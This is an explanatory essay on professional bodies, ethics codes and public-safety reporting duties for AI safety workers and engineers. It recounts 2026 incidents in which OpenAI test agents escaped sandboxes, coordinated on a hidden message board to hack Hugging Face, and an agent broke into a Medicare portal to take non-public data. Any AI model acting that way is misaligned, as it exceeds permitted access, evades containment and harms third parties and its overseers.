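# Professional associations, ethics codes and public-safety duties for people who work on AI safety

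## What is a profession, and is AI safety one?

AI safety is the work of finding out how advanced AI systems could cause harm and making that harm less likely. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, study why models behave in ways nobody intended, and advise on whether a model is fit to release. They also monitor AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often unsupervised. Many are employees of frontier AI companies, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

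Most older occupations on which public safety depends have a formal structure. Doctors and structural engineers, for example, must qualify before they practise, and they answer to bodies that have written codes and can end their careers. The codes usually include some form of public-safety duty, an obligation to put public safety above the wishes of an employer or client. People who work on AI safety have almost none of this structure, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 made that gap a practical concern.

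### The marks of a profession

A profession, as the term is used here, has its own body of knowledge, rules about who may enter, a code of conduct and the power to discipline members. In fields where mistakes kill people, it also has a duty to someone other than whoever is paying. Many jobs require skill and conscience but are not professions in this sense.

These features are connected. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, so somebody who can judge it has to decide who gets to operate. In a 2016 guide to professional ethics, University of Oxford researchers describe a "power gradient" between professionals, who have the expertise, and clients and the public, who mostly don't. Codes are meant to soften it. Members promise to keep their skills up to date, to be honest with clients and the public, and to avoid doing harm. Discipline helps enforce these promises, and in some professions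 a person who loses membership of the professional body can no longer practise. The Oxford researchers also warn that because having a code raises an occupation's standing, a code can lapse into "mere window dressing".

The duty to outsiders is unusual because it can require people to act against whoever pays them. It exists to protect those who could be harmed by work they had no say in. A developer pays the engineer for a bridge, for example, but drivers could die if it collapses. Societies have tended to write such duties down late. Much of medical ethics dates from the Nuremberg trials and the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

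### What the different bodies can do

People use "professional body" loosely for at least five sorts of organisation. It is useful to distinguish them by the power each has over its members and the help it can give them.

| Body | To a member | For a member | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned society | Reject a paper, withdraw an honour | Publish and recognise research, introduce colleagues | The Royal Society |
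| Advocacy body | End the membership | Campaign for a shared cause | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Trade union | Expel | Bargain over pay, represent the member in a dispute, organise a strike | United Auto Workers |
| Professional association | Investigate under a code, suspend or expel (the person can usually go on working) | Vouch for competence, give advice, sometimes help with legal costs | BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT |
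| Statutory regulator | Take away the right to do the work | Very little, since its job is to protect the public | A US state medical board |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. The British Medical Association is a registered trade union that also issues ethical guidance and owns a leading medical journal, but it cannot stop a doctor from practising.

People often confuse licences, certifications and protected titles. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. A surgeon in the United States, for example, needs one from a state medical board, and operating without it is a crime. A certification is a voluntary credential that shows competence. American gyms often want their personal trainers to have one, but a trainer without it breaks no law. A protected title limits who may use an occupation's name, but not who may do the work. Anyone in Britain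 may design a house, but only someone on the Architects Registration Board's register may do business as an "architect".

Of the three, the licence gives an employee by far the most leverage. An engineer who refuses to sign an unsafe design can point out that they might lose their licence for signing it, and that any licensed replacement will face the same risk. An employee can't make that argument with a certificate the employer never needed.

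### Who does AI safety work

Four groups do most AI safety work. Safety staff are employees of AI companies whose job is to assess or reduce the dangers of their employer's models. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, test models or investigate incidents, usually with access that the company grants. University researchers work on much the same technical problems. Governments have also set up institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

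Of the criteria for a profession, AI safety comes closest to meeting the one on knowledge. It has a research literature and some recognisable methods, such as reading the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. But the knowledge is young, and practitioners improvise a lot. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood investigated the biggest incident of 2026. Three researchers had six days to get through well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They couldn't read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Jackson and Ford count the three among the most respected people in the field,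 and that even they had to improvise suggests that nobody could yet write a qualifying exam for it.

There is a deeper difficulty about knowledge, which the University of Oxford researchers saw ten years ago. Professional codes take for granted that the professional has control over the product. With machine learning, the makers may not understand how a system reaches its results and may be unable to predict what it will do. Professions judge misconduct against a standard of care, meaning what a competent member would have done in the same spot. Where even the best people are guessing, that standard is hard to fix. (Medicine had the same trouble for most of its history and formed a profession anyway, so the point may count more against strict rules than against having a profession at all.)

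No professional body controls entry to AI safety work, and anyone can use the title "AI safety researcher". Companies hire safety staff from machine learning, computer security, physics, philosophy and other fields, and the hiring manager alone decides whom to accept.

People who work on AI safety are subject to codes and discipline through their employer rather than their occupation. A government scientist works under civil-service rules. An academic may have to follow an ethics protocol as a condition of a grant. Outside evaluators are bound by the terms they agreed with the company that gave them access, and company staff by their employment contracts. Someone who moves from a university to an AI company therefore comes under a different code, though the work may be nearly identical. Computing societies have codes for their voluntary members, and a newer body, the International Association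 for Safe and Ethical AI, has begun to bring together people from the field, but expulsion from any of these would not stop a person from working. If a safety researcher's careless evaluation led to the release of a dangerous model, the employer could fire them and another company could hire them the next week.

That leaves the duty to outsiders. Many people in AI safety feel one strongly, and some took up the work because of it. But a private conviction is not an obligation that a third party can enforce or that an employee can cite to a manager. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, described such an obligation at a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026, saying that professionalism includes moments when "you're required to challenge something, even if doing so is awkward". O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that BCS is leading a consortium for the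 British government to lay the foundations of what Logan calls an "emerging profession" of AI assurance, the checking of AI systems on behalf of those who buy, use or regulate them. In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted some recognised ethical training or certification. BCS is not neutral, since it would be an obvious supplier of such a credential, but the demand looks real.

AI assurance is probably an emerging profession, but AI safety as a whole is not a profession as of the end of 2026. It has part of a body of knowledge and a widespread sense of duty, and it lacks entry rules, a common code of ethics and a disciplinary process.

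### Where this leaves an employee

A safety staff member at an American company who thinks a model is dangerous starts with the same fairly weak legal position as any other employee there.

Employment in nearly every US state is "at will", meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute rules out that reason. Statutes forbid firing someone because of their race, for example, or for reporting certain kinds of lawbreaking. An employee who raises a general worry that a model could hurt people may not be protected. Most other rich countries require employers to give a fair reason for dismissal, but the leading Western AI companies and most of their staff are American.

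New employees also sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover unreleased models, test results and internal incidents. A useful warning would draw nearly everything in it from this material. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who had exposed a serious danger, but the employee would find that out only after the company had sued.

AI companies also pay a large part of salaries in shares or options that vest, meaning that they become the employee's property in instalments, commonly over four years. If a researcher's $2 million grant vests evenly over 48 months and the company dismisses her after 18, she keeps 18/48 of it, or $750,000, and loses $1.25 million. She can calculate this loss in advance, so it can influence her even if the company never threatens her.

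Good AI researchers are scarce, and most could find another well-paid job quickly, unlike a nurse in a one-hospital town. But resigning has drawbacks for safety, because the person who leaves loses access to the models and the meetings, usually stays bound by the confidentiality agreement, and makes room for someone who may object less. Several safety staff still resigned publicly in 2026. Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham law professor who wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession, told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that professional standing would let engineers dissent from an order without having to resign.

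### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on a very hard set of computer-hacking problems. The models were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access. They escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found by its models.

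How people responded matters more to the question of professional duty than the hacking does. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Jackson and Ford add that a second team found related evidence on 27 June. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, fixed what they could see and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the main attack came within days.

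Even then OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. It has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

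A professional duty to escalate might have helped a little, but better monitoring would very likely have helped more. Someone personally obliged to report signs of danger to their superiors might have pushed the May observation harder. But such a duty works only when people recognise those signs, and by OpenAI's account nobody yet understood the wider implications.

The second incident is a cleaner test because the company knew about the breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and turned to another, Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.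 They show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

OpenAI emailed its warning 83 days after the breach, and had the incident in its records for at least 29 of those days. Services Australia's staff did not see the email until about a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

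In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describes the data as aggregated medical statistics that include no individual records. He calls the impact "relatively minor" and the delay "utterly unacceptable", and both judgements seem right. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the company had been open and constructive since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

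Marles also said that a government taskforce would examine whether the breach was illegal and whether the law is adequate for AI agents. That inquiry is about the company. The security team members who had the breach on file in August had no separate professional duty to make sure that Services Australia knew about it. It was up to their employer to decide when to tell the agency and through which inbox.

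## Which associations and codes cover AI safety work today?

Several associations are open to people who work on AI safety, and at least one has a written rule that closely fits the Medicare case. None of them could have made OpenAI's staff follow that rule. The associations vary a lot in what they require of members, and the one whose name best fits the field appears to require the least.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

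The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) grew out of the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that is now an affiliate, progress towards cooperation between governments then stalled. In May 2024 a steering committee began to set up a global civil-society organisation to advocate for safe and ethical AI. Its chair was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has long warned that people could lose control of advanced systems. The association incorporated as a nonprofit in November 2024.

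Its most visible activity has been two conferences in Paris. The first took place in February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. It ended with a ten-point call to action, and Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) lists its audience as policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. The points included binding safety standards and more public money for research. The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, and drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). Russell warned in his speech there about AI agents escaping human control, as The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports, and OpenAI's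 agents escaped their sandboxes five months later.

IASEAI has more than 2,000 members. Organisations can join as affiliates, and 136 had done so by January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the association's first question-and-answer webinar. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate. IASEAI's Council develops policy and gives strategic guidance in four areas: community, research, policy and education. The community committee includes people from IBM, Hugging Face and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

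The policy area has the most detailed plans. The Council's priorities for 2026 included a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, privacy for conversations with AI, limits on autonomous weapons, and rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them. It also wanted "red lines", which would require developers to prove before releasing a system that it is incapable of certain behaviours, such as self-replication. Nearly all of this concerns what governments should demand of companies, with very little about how members should behave at work.

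CDAC Network, whose executive director sits on the Council, describes the association's structure but doesn't mention a code that members must accept, a procedure for expelling anyone, or help for members in disputes with their employers. These may still exist, since an affiliate might leave them out. According to Stellar Moments, the 2026 list's limits on autonomous weapons might include a principle binding on members, similar to the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. If the leadership was still considering this in January 2026, members presumably had no binding rule on weapons then, and quite possibly no binding rules at all.

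Helping members in disputes would also cost money. IASEAI runs on volunteers and refuses gifts from companies, which keeps it independent of the firms that employ most safety staff but probably leaves little to spend on lawyers for members those firms dismiss.

### AAAI's code

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a much older scientific society, best known for its annual research conference. Its Executive Council adopted an ethics code on 28 January 2019, adapted from the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists.

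Under the AAAI code, the public good is always the primary consideration. The code requires AI professionals to report any sign of a risk that might result in harm. If their leaders don't act, whistleblowing "may be necessary". The code also says that capricious or misguided reports can do harm, so professionals must assess the situation carefully before reporting.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and her manager buries the result. The code requires her to report the risk, which she has done. It also requires her to keep her employer's information confidential, unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Burying the result may be legal, but it may well violate the code, because the code requires professionals to minimise harm and report major risks to "appropriate parties". On that reading,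 she may take the test results outside the company, but only to "appropriate authorities", which the code does not specify.

She would be doing so at her own risk, because the code says that anyone who breaks a rule must accept responsibility for the consequences. It also advises people to challenge a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it. Membership in a society gives a researcher with $1.25 million in unvested shares little reason to accept that risk.

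Two other provisions bear directly on the incidents of 2026. One calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning: if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Almost every frontier model falls under that description. The other asks AI professionals to make sure that people affected by a data breach get timely and clear notice, along with guidance on what to do. An AAAI member on OpenAI's security team could have cited this in August 2026 to argue for telling Services Australia at once, and through a better channel than an inbox for public tip-offs. (Whoever drafted the provision was probably thinking of companies that lose their own customers' data, not of companies whose AI breaks into somebody else's, but the wording covers both.)

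Enforcement of the AAAI code is weak. The code is meant for everyone in AI, including students, but AAAI can discipline only its members. A member who sees a violation "should consider" reporting it, and the Executive Council or a committee "may" review the report. The penalties go up to expulsion. The code lists no cases in which AAAI has punished anyone, and it has no provision for helping a member who suffers for obeying it.

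AAAI would also struggle to investigate a safety complaint if it received one. If the complaint were that a lab ignored a dangerous test result, the evidence would be on the lab's servers, and AAAI has no power to demand it. AAAI has a separate code of conduct for its conferences, under which it can likewise end a person's membership. Harassment complaints under that code should be easier to investigate, because the harassment happens at AAAI's own event, often in front of witnesses.

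### BCS and the British plan for AI assurance

BCS, the British IT institute, has members ranging from students to senior executives. Its general code of conduct requires them to have due regard for public health, privacy and security. The code is stricter than AAAI's about confidentiality. Members may not disclose an employer's confidential information unless the employer agrees or the law requires it, so the evaluator with the virus result would be less free to disclose it under this code than under AAAI's. BCS can expel members who break these rules. It would like every public-sector technology job to require registration under a code, but it can only recommend this to the government.

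BCS's more important work for AI is on a new code for a narrower group, people who work in AI assurance. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to help AI assurance become a profession. BCS leads the consortium that started this work for the government in June 2026, with an initial term of one year. Founding members include the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

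One group within the consortium is writing a voluntary, government-backed code of ethics for people who do AI assurance. BCS says the code will cover behaviour, independence and accountability, and expects that practitioners will probably show they follow it through a professional register. The code and the registration process are both due in the first year, by about the middle of 2027. Other groups are defining the skills assurance requires, comparing British data standards with foreign ones, and planning the profession's longer-term growth.

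A fifth group is studying what information people need to check an AI system and what stops them from getting it. It will recommend good practice to the companies that commission the checks. This could matter more to outside evaluators than the ethics code, because they can't report what is in evidence they never see. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

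It is unclear whether the code will cover safety staff at AI companies. Outside evaluators fit the government's idea of assurance well, since they check systems they didn't build. Employees who test their own company's models might count as internal assurance, like internal auditors at big companies. The consortium has listed the choice between internal and third-party assurance as a question to explore. If it chooses only third parties, the code will exclude most of the people who see dangerous results first.

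The plan is also partly an industrial policy. At the launch, BCS said the British assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and cited government analysis that it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads an advisory group that will give industry a voice throughout the process, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A code written to help a market grow could easily be weak on cases where a practitioner has to defy a paying client. But customers want assurance they can trust, so the industry has some commercial reason to want an enforceable code.

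### A code for space safety

The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS), another association of safety specialists, works in a field where accidents also kill people. It is based in the Netherlands and has individual and corporate members. Its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* fits on one page. After a preamble about fairness and the association's reputation, the first numbered clause requires members to take care that their work creates "no avoidable danger of death or injury". AAAI's code is several thousand words long and covers topics ranging from copyright to office ergonomics.

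The space code's fifth clause applies when someone overrules or neglects a member's professional advice. The member must take all reasonable steps to make sure that person knows of any danger that could result. The member doesn't have to persuade them, but must leave them unable to claim ignorance later, which in practice would probably mean a written warning. An AI company could adopt this clause immediately. It would have done little about the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026, since nobody had yet grasped the danger, but it would suit a researcher who advises against releasing a model and is overruled.

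The seventh clause partly undoes this by forbidding members to publicly criticise other members, "individual or corporate", or do anything that could tarnish their public image. If the person who overruled the advice works for a corporate member, the safety specialist can warn them as forcefully as she likes in private but would break the code by going to the press. The first clause arguably conflicts with the seventh, and the code doesn't rank them. Breaking any clause is "inconsistent with membership", but the page sets out no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken one.

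An association for AI safety staff would also be tempted to protect AI companies if it let them join. IASEAI already has affiliates from industry, but it is less likely to protect them because it refuses corporate gifts.

### Reich's norms and the "Hinton Oath"

Other people have proposed rules for AI developers without tying them to any association. In an interview with Stanford HAI (*Rob Reich*, 2022), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager", newly aware of its powers but short on judgement. He points out that computer science dates only from the 1950s and 60s, and that its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s. Medicine and law have had far longer to develop professional norms.

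Reich's model is the way biomedical researchers handled the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped convene researchers and their professional societies, who adopted a moratorium on using it to edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a scientist in China edited embryos anyway, conferences withdrew their invitations, no journal would publish him, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich says almost nobody can name an AI scientist who was ostracised like this over a model they built.

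He wants developers to study how a model could harm marginalised groups before release, get consent before scraping personal data, and limit the use of facial recognition. He also suggests impact statements, outside audits, and review boards like those that vet medical experiments. Stanford has tried a version of these boards, requiring researchers who apply for certain grants to pass an ethics review first. He thinks company codes achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them, because the bad practice moves to another company.

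Peers would do much of the enforcing under this scheme, helped by auditors and existing government agencies. Ostracism would hurt employees of frontier AI companies much less than academics, who can't build a career without journals and conferences. Much of the most important work at these companies stays unpublished, and a company can keep paying whomever it likes. Reich's examples come from 2022 and concern bias, privacy and surveillance, so the approach would need new norms for models that might escape or help to build weapons.

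The surgeon Dana Suskind drafted an oath for AI engineers in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (TIME, 2025). She calls it the Hinton Oath, after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that AI systems could evolve beyond human control. Some of its nine promises are broad, such as using one's skills to improve human life. Others are more specific. Engineers would promise to be open about the data a system uses, to build nothing designed to deceive people, and to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks.

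The sixth promise is the most demanding: "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Read literally, it would bar an engineer from helping to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall them once others have downloaded copies. It would probably also rule out the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026, though the engineers thought at the time that the sandboxes would contain them.

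None of the Hinton Oath's nine promises mentions employers, reporting a danger, or what to do when a manager says no. Suskind doesn't name anyone to enforce the oath either. She offers it as a starting point for people who know the field better, and was inspired by her son's white coat ceremony, where new medical students recite an oath. A medical board can later take away those students' licences, but an AI engineer who broke the Hinton Oath would face no outside penalty.

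### The codes compared

| Body or proposal | Who may join | Duty to the public | Position on employers | Sanctions | Recorded use over AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASEAI | Individuals; organisations as affiliates | No members' code known; a rule on autonomous weapons under discussion in January 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| AAAI | People who work in or study AI | Public good comes first; report risks | Confidentiality gives way to evidence of a violation | Up to expulsion | None known |
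| BCS (general code) | IT workers and students | Due regard for public health, privacy and security | Keep secrets unless the employer or the law permits disclosure | Up to expulsion | None known |
| British AI assurance code | AI assurance practitioners | Due by mid-2027 | Will include standards on independence | Possibly removal from a register | None |
| IAASS | Space safety specialists and companies | No avoidable danger of death or injury | Warn whoever overrules you; never criticise members in public | Violation "inconsistent with membership" | None known |
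| Reich's norms | Nobody joins; they would apply to all AI developers | Study harms before release | The same norms at every company | Ostracism, audits, regulators | None in AI that Reich knew of in 2022 |
| Hinton Oath | Any AI engineer who takes it | Build nothing that people can't oversee, control or reverse | None | None | None |

### Campaign groups or young professions?

Arguably, none of these is a professional body for AI safety. AAAI is mainly a scientific society that runs conferences. IASEAI also runs conferences, and otherwise it campaigns. According to CDAC Network, IASEAI's founders set out to create a civil-society voice, which is different from a body that judges its own members. Campaigning could even make it harder for IASEAI to be seen as an impartial judge. In the January 2026 webinar, Russell suggested that training giant models nobody understands may be the wrong way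 to build AI, since it can't support the safety guarantees people need. He may be right, but a company that builds its models this way would not accept his association as a neutral judge of its employees' conduct.

The usual reply is that older professions also began as societies. British doctors founded what became the British Medical Association in 1832, when nobody had to be on a national register to practise medicine. Parliament created the register, and a council to run it, in 1858. On this view, IASEAI, barely two years old, is roughly where medicine was in the 1830s. Reich expresses the same hope that the field will mature by comparing it to a teenager.

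A society can come first, as the reply argues, but its example is one of the successes. BCS was founded in 1957 and AAAI in 1979, yet neither can stop anyone from writing software. British medicine needed an Act of Parliament to get from a society to a register with legal force. The CRISPR case is more encouraging for a body without legal powers, because scientists agreed on a limit and punished the man who crossed it before any court did, although it was the state that imprisoned him.

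Enforcing the weapons principle would be a good first test of whether IASEAI can become more than a campaign. The association would have to define the forbidden work, hear complaints and expel a member. It would also learn how much people value membership, because an engineer who builds autonomous weapons can decline to join or let the subscription lapse. The members who stay will mostly be people who never intended to build such weapons.

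## What must an engineer do when an employer endangers the public?

The strictest American code requires an engineer to warn her employer and tell an outside authority if the employer overrules her on a danger to life. She must also refuse to sign plans that break engineering standards. Much of this is law for licensed engineers. Computing societies have adopted the principle, but their codes mostly leave it unclear whether anyone must report a danger outside the company.

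### From the client to the public

The first American engineering codes gave priority to the client. In March 1912, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation (Luegenbiehl and Davis, *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, 1992). Under it, engineers owed the public little more than education, such as discouraging exaggerated claims about engineering. By 1915 every major American engineering society had a code. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted its own in 1914, and has acknowledged that it covered dealings with clients and other engineers but left out the public (ASCE, 2007).

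In 1947, eight major societies accepted a set of canons from an umbrella body, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development. The canons asked engineers to have "due regard" for public safety. This was a fairly weak duty, since an engineer could give safety due regard and still decide that a client's deadline mattered more. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, went further. Its rules of professional conduct, in force from 1957 to 1964, told engineers to regard their duty to the public welfare as "paramount", meaning above everything else.

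Most other societies did not put public welfare first in their codes until the 1970s. Hoke (2011), ASCE's general counsel, describes how the US Department of Justice objected to ASCE's rule against competing on price. ASCE dropped the rule and reviewed the whole code, and the reviewers noticed that it never mentioned public welfare. Engineering was also recovering from a scandal in which Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned during an investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract. On 25 September 1976, ASCE's board approved a new code, whose first canon required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". According to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Ethics*, almost all the engineering societies made the same change in the mid-1970s.

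ASCE's disciplinary committee objected that the new code was ambiguous and hard to enforce, and said it could not have investigated some of its current or past cases under the new canons. The board went ahead with the code anyway. The committee had a point, because it is much easier to prove that an engineer undercut a rival's fee than that he gave public safety too little weight.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members work closest to AI, was about forty years late in making public safety "paramount" in its code. The 1990 code committed members only to "accept responsibility" for making decisions consistent with public safety, and a November 2013 revision kept that phrase (IEEE, 2013). The code included the word "paramount" by 2017, the date of the version in NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics* (2019).

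### What the NSPE code requires

The current NSPE code, last revised in July 2019, gives an engineer in trouble the most detailed instructions. It covers two situations.

If somebody overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The "and" means that telling her employer or client is not enough if there is also a suitable authority.

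In the second case, an engineer's employer wants her to complete, sign or seal (stamp as certified) plans that don't meet engineering standards. She must refuse, and if the employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

An engineer must report a danger to the public, but the specific rule on refusing work applies only when the work fails to meet standards. A new kind of structure might be dangerous yet violate no standard, because nobody has written one for it. The engineer would have to report the danger, but to justify refusing the work she would have to rely on the general canon about public safety.

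The code allows engineers to reveal an employer's information where the law or the code authorises or requires it, but another rule forbids them to disclose confidential business or technical information without consent, and lists no exceptions. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which has interpreted the code since 1954, resolved this conflict in Case 89-7, about an engineer who had kept a client's confidence. The board held that matters of public health and safety "must take precedence".

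The board set out the order of steps in an opinion that predates the 1964 code. In the case that NSPE describes, a manufacturer's automated transit system fails its final tests. The engineer in charge reports the failure, but his superiors ship the system without telling the customer. He objects and they ignore him. The board decided that he had to go further. He should exhaust every appeal inside the company, tell the company that he intends to go outside it, and then give the facts to the customer and the responsible authorities. An AI researcher whose company was about to release a model that had failed its safety tests could follow the same steps, but she might have trouble working out who the responsible authorities were.

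The duty does not extend to excessive cost or delay that endangers nobody. In Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence contractor complained repeatedly that a subcontractor's work was too expensive and too slow, and his employer put him on three months' probation. NSPE reports that the board found he had a right, as a matter of personal conscience, to keep pressing his complaint or go to the authorities, but no duty to do either, because nobody's health or safety was at stake. In an earlier case, the board had found that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it.

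In both cases, the board warned that the engineers could lose their jobs, and the code contains no promise of help if they do. For decades the code also discouraged engineers from acting together. According to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the society added a provision on strikes in 1965 and dropped its ban on strikes and other "collective coercive action" only in 2001.

### Three computing codes

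Members of IEEE promise to hold public safety paramount and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public". The word "might" sets a low threshold for disclosure, but the code doesn't specify whom to tell, so a member could arguably comply by writing to her manager, a regulator or a newspaper. The code doesn't expressly require members to refuse dangerous work, and it doesn't address employers' secrets. Members also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations, but this binds only managers who belong to IEEE, not the companies they work for.

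The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in June 2018. AAAI adapted its own code from this one, including the passage on reporting risks and whistleblowing. The previous ACM code had nearly the same passage, but it limited the duty to dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". ACM (2018) extended the duty to report to superiors to any risk that might result in harm, but reporting outside the organization is still optional. The code also makes a professional's own ethical judgement the "final guide" on whether to accept an assignment, which gives her a right to refuse but doesn't oblige her to do so.

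The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* is the oldest and strictest of the three. The society, IEEE's branch for computing, wrote it with ACM in 1999 for software engineers. Under the code, engineers may approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief that it is safe". They must disclose any actual or potential danger to "appropriate persons or authorities", and they must keep their employer's secrets only where doing so is consistent with the law and the public interest. Managers must not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns. Engineers should also make sure their employers know they have committed to the code, presumably so that a later refusal doesn't come as a surprise.

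The software code's rule on approval reverses the burden of proof in the NSPE code, which requires an engineer to report when she thinks life is in danger. Under the software code, she must withhold approval unless she has good grounds to think the product is safe, even if she knows of no danger.

The words "shall, as appropriate" introduce nearly all of the software code's duties, though, so an engineer under pressure could persuade herself that disclosure wasn't appropriate. The phrase "persons or authorities" also seems to let her report the danger only to her manager.

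### Refusing, warning and going outside

A code can call for an engineer to warn her employer, refuse to take part, or tell an outside authority. Warning an employer is usually part of the job. An engineer who refuses to take part may lose her job, but she still keeps the employer's secrets. If she tells an outside authority, she can both lose her job and be sued.

| Code | Refuse | Tell the employer | Tell an outside authority |
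|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Must, if plans break engineering standards | Must, if overruled and life or property is in danger | Must, if there is an appropriate one |
| Software engineering (1999) | Must withhold approval without good grounds to believe the software is safe, "as appropriate" | Must, "as appropriate" | Unclear, since telling an appropriate person may be enough |
| ACM (2018) | May decline an assignment | Must | May |
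| IEEE | No express duty | Must disclose, but the code names no recipient | Must disclose, but the code names no recipient |

Engineering societies also disagree on whether an engineer must report a danger outside the employer. NCEES's summary shows that chemical engineers had to formally advise their employers of a danger, but beyond that only had to "consider further disclosure, if warranted". The nuclear and petroleum engineers' codes used similar language. Under ASCE's 2017 code, an overruled engineer was to inform the client or employer of the possible consequences. A separate clause required her to report another person or firm to the proper authority, in writing, if she had reason to believe they had broken the safety canon. Her own employer is presumably a firm, so the two clauses together might have required her to report it, but she would have had to infer that.

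### What a licence adds

Luegenbiehl and Davis thought an engineering society was unlikely even to expel a member for ignoring its code. State licensing boards are a more serious threat.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the organisation of America's licensing boards, publishes model rules for states to adopt. One rule, which closely follows the NSPE code, requires a licensed engineer to notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority when somebody overrules her and the public's health, safety or welfare is in danger. Another requires her to tell the licensing board if she has reason to believe anyone has broken the rules on engineering practice.

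These rules become law when a state writes them into its regulations. Utah did so by reference. The text in *Code of Conduct*, published by the state's society of land surveyors (UCLS), lists failure to follow the NCEES rules as misconduct for licensees. Licensing boards can typically investigate a complaint, then reprimand or fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke her licence. An engineer who keeps quiet about an unsafe building to please her employer therefore risks her right to work for other employers too.

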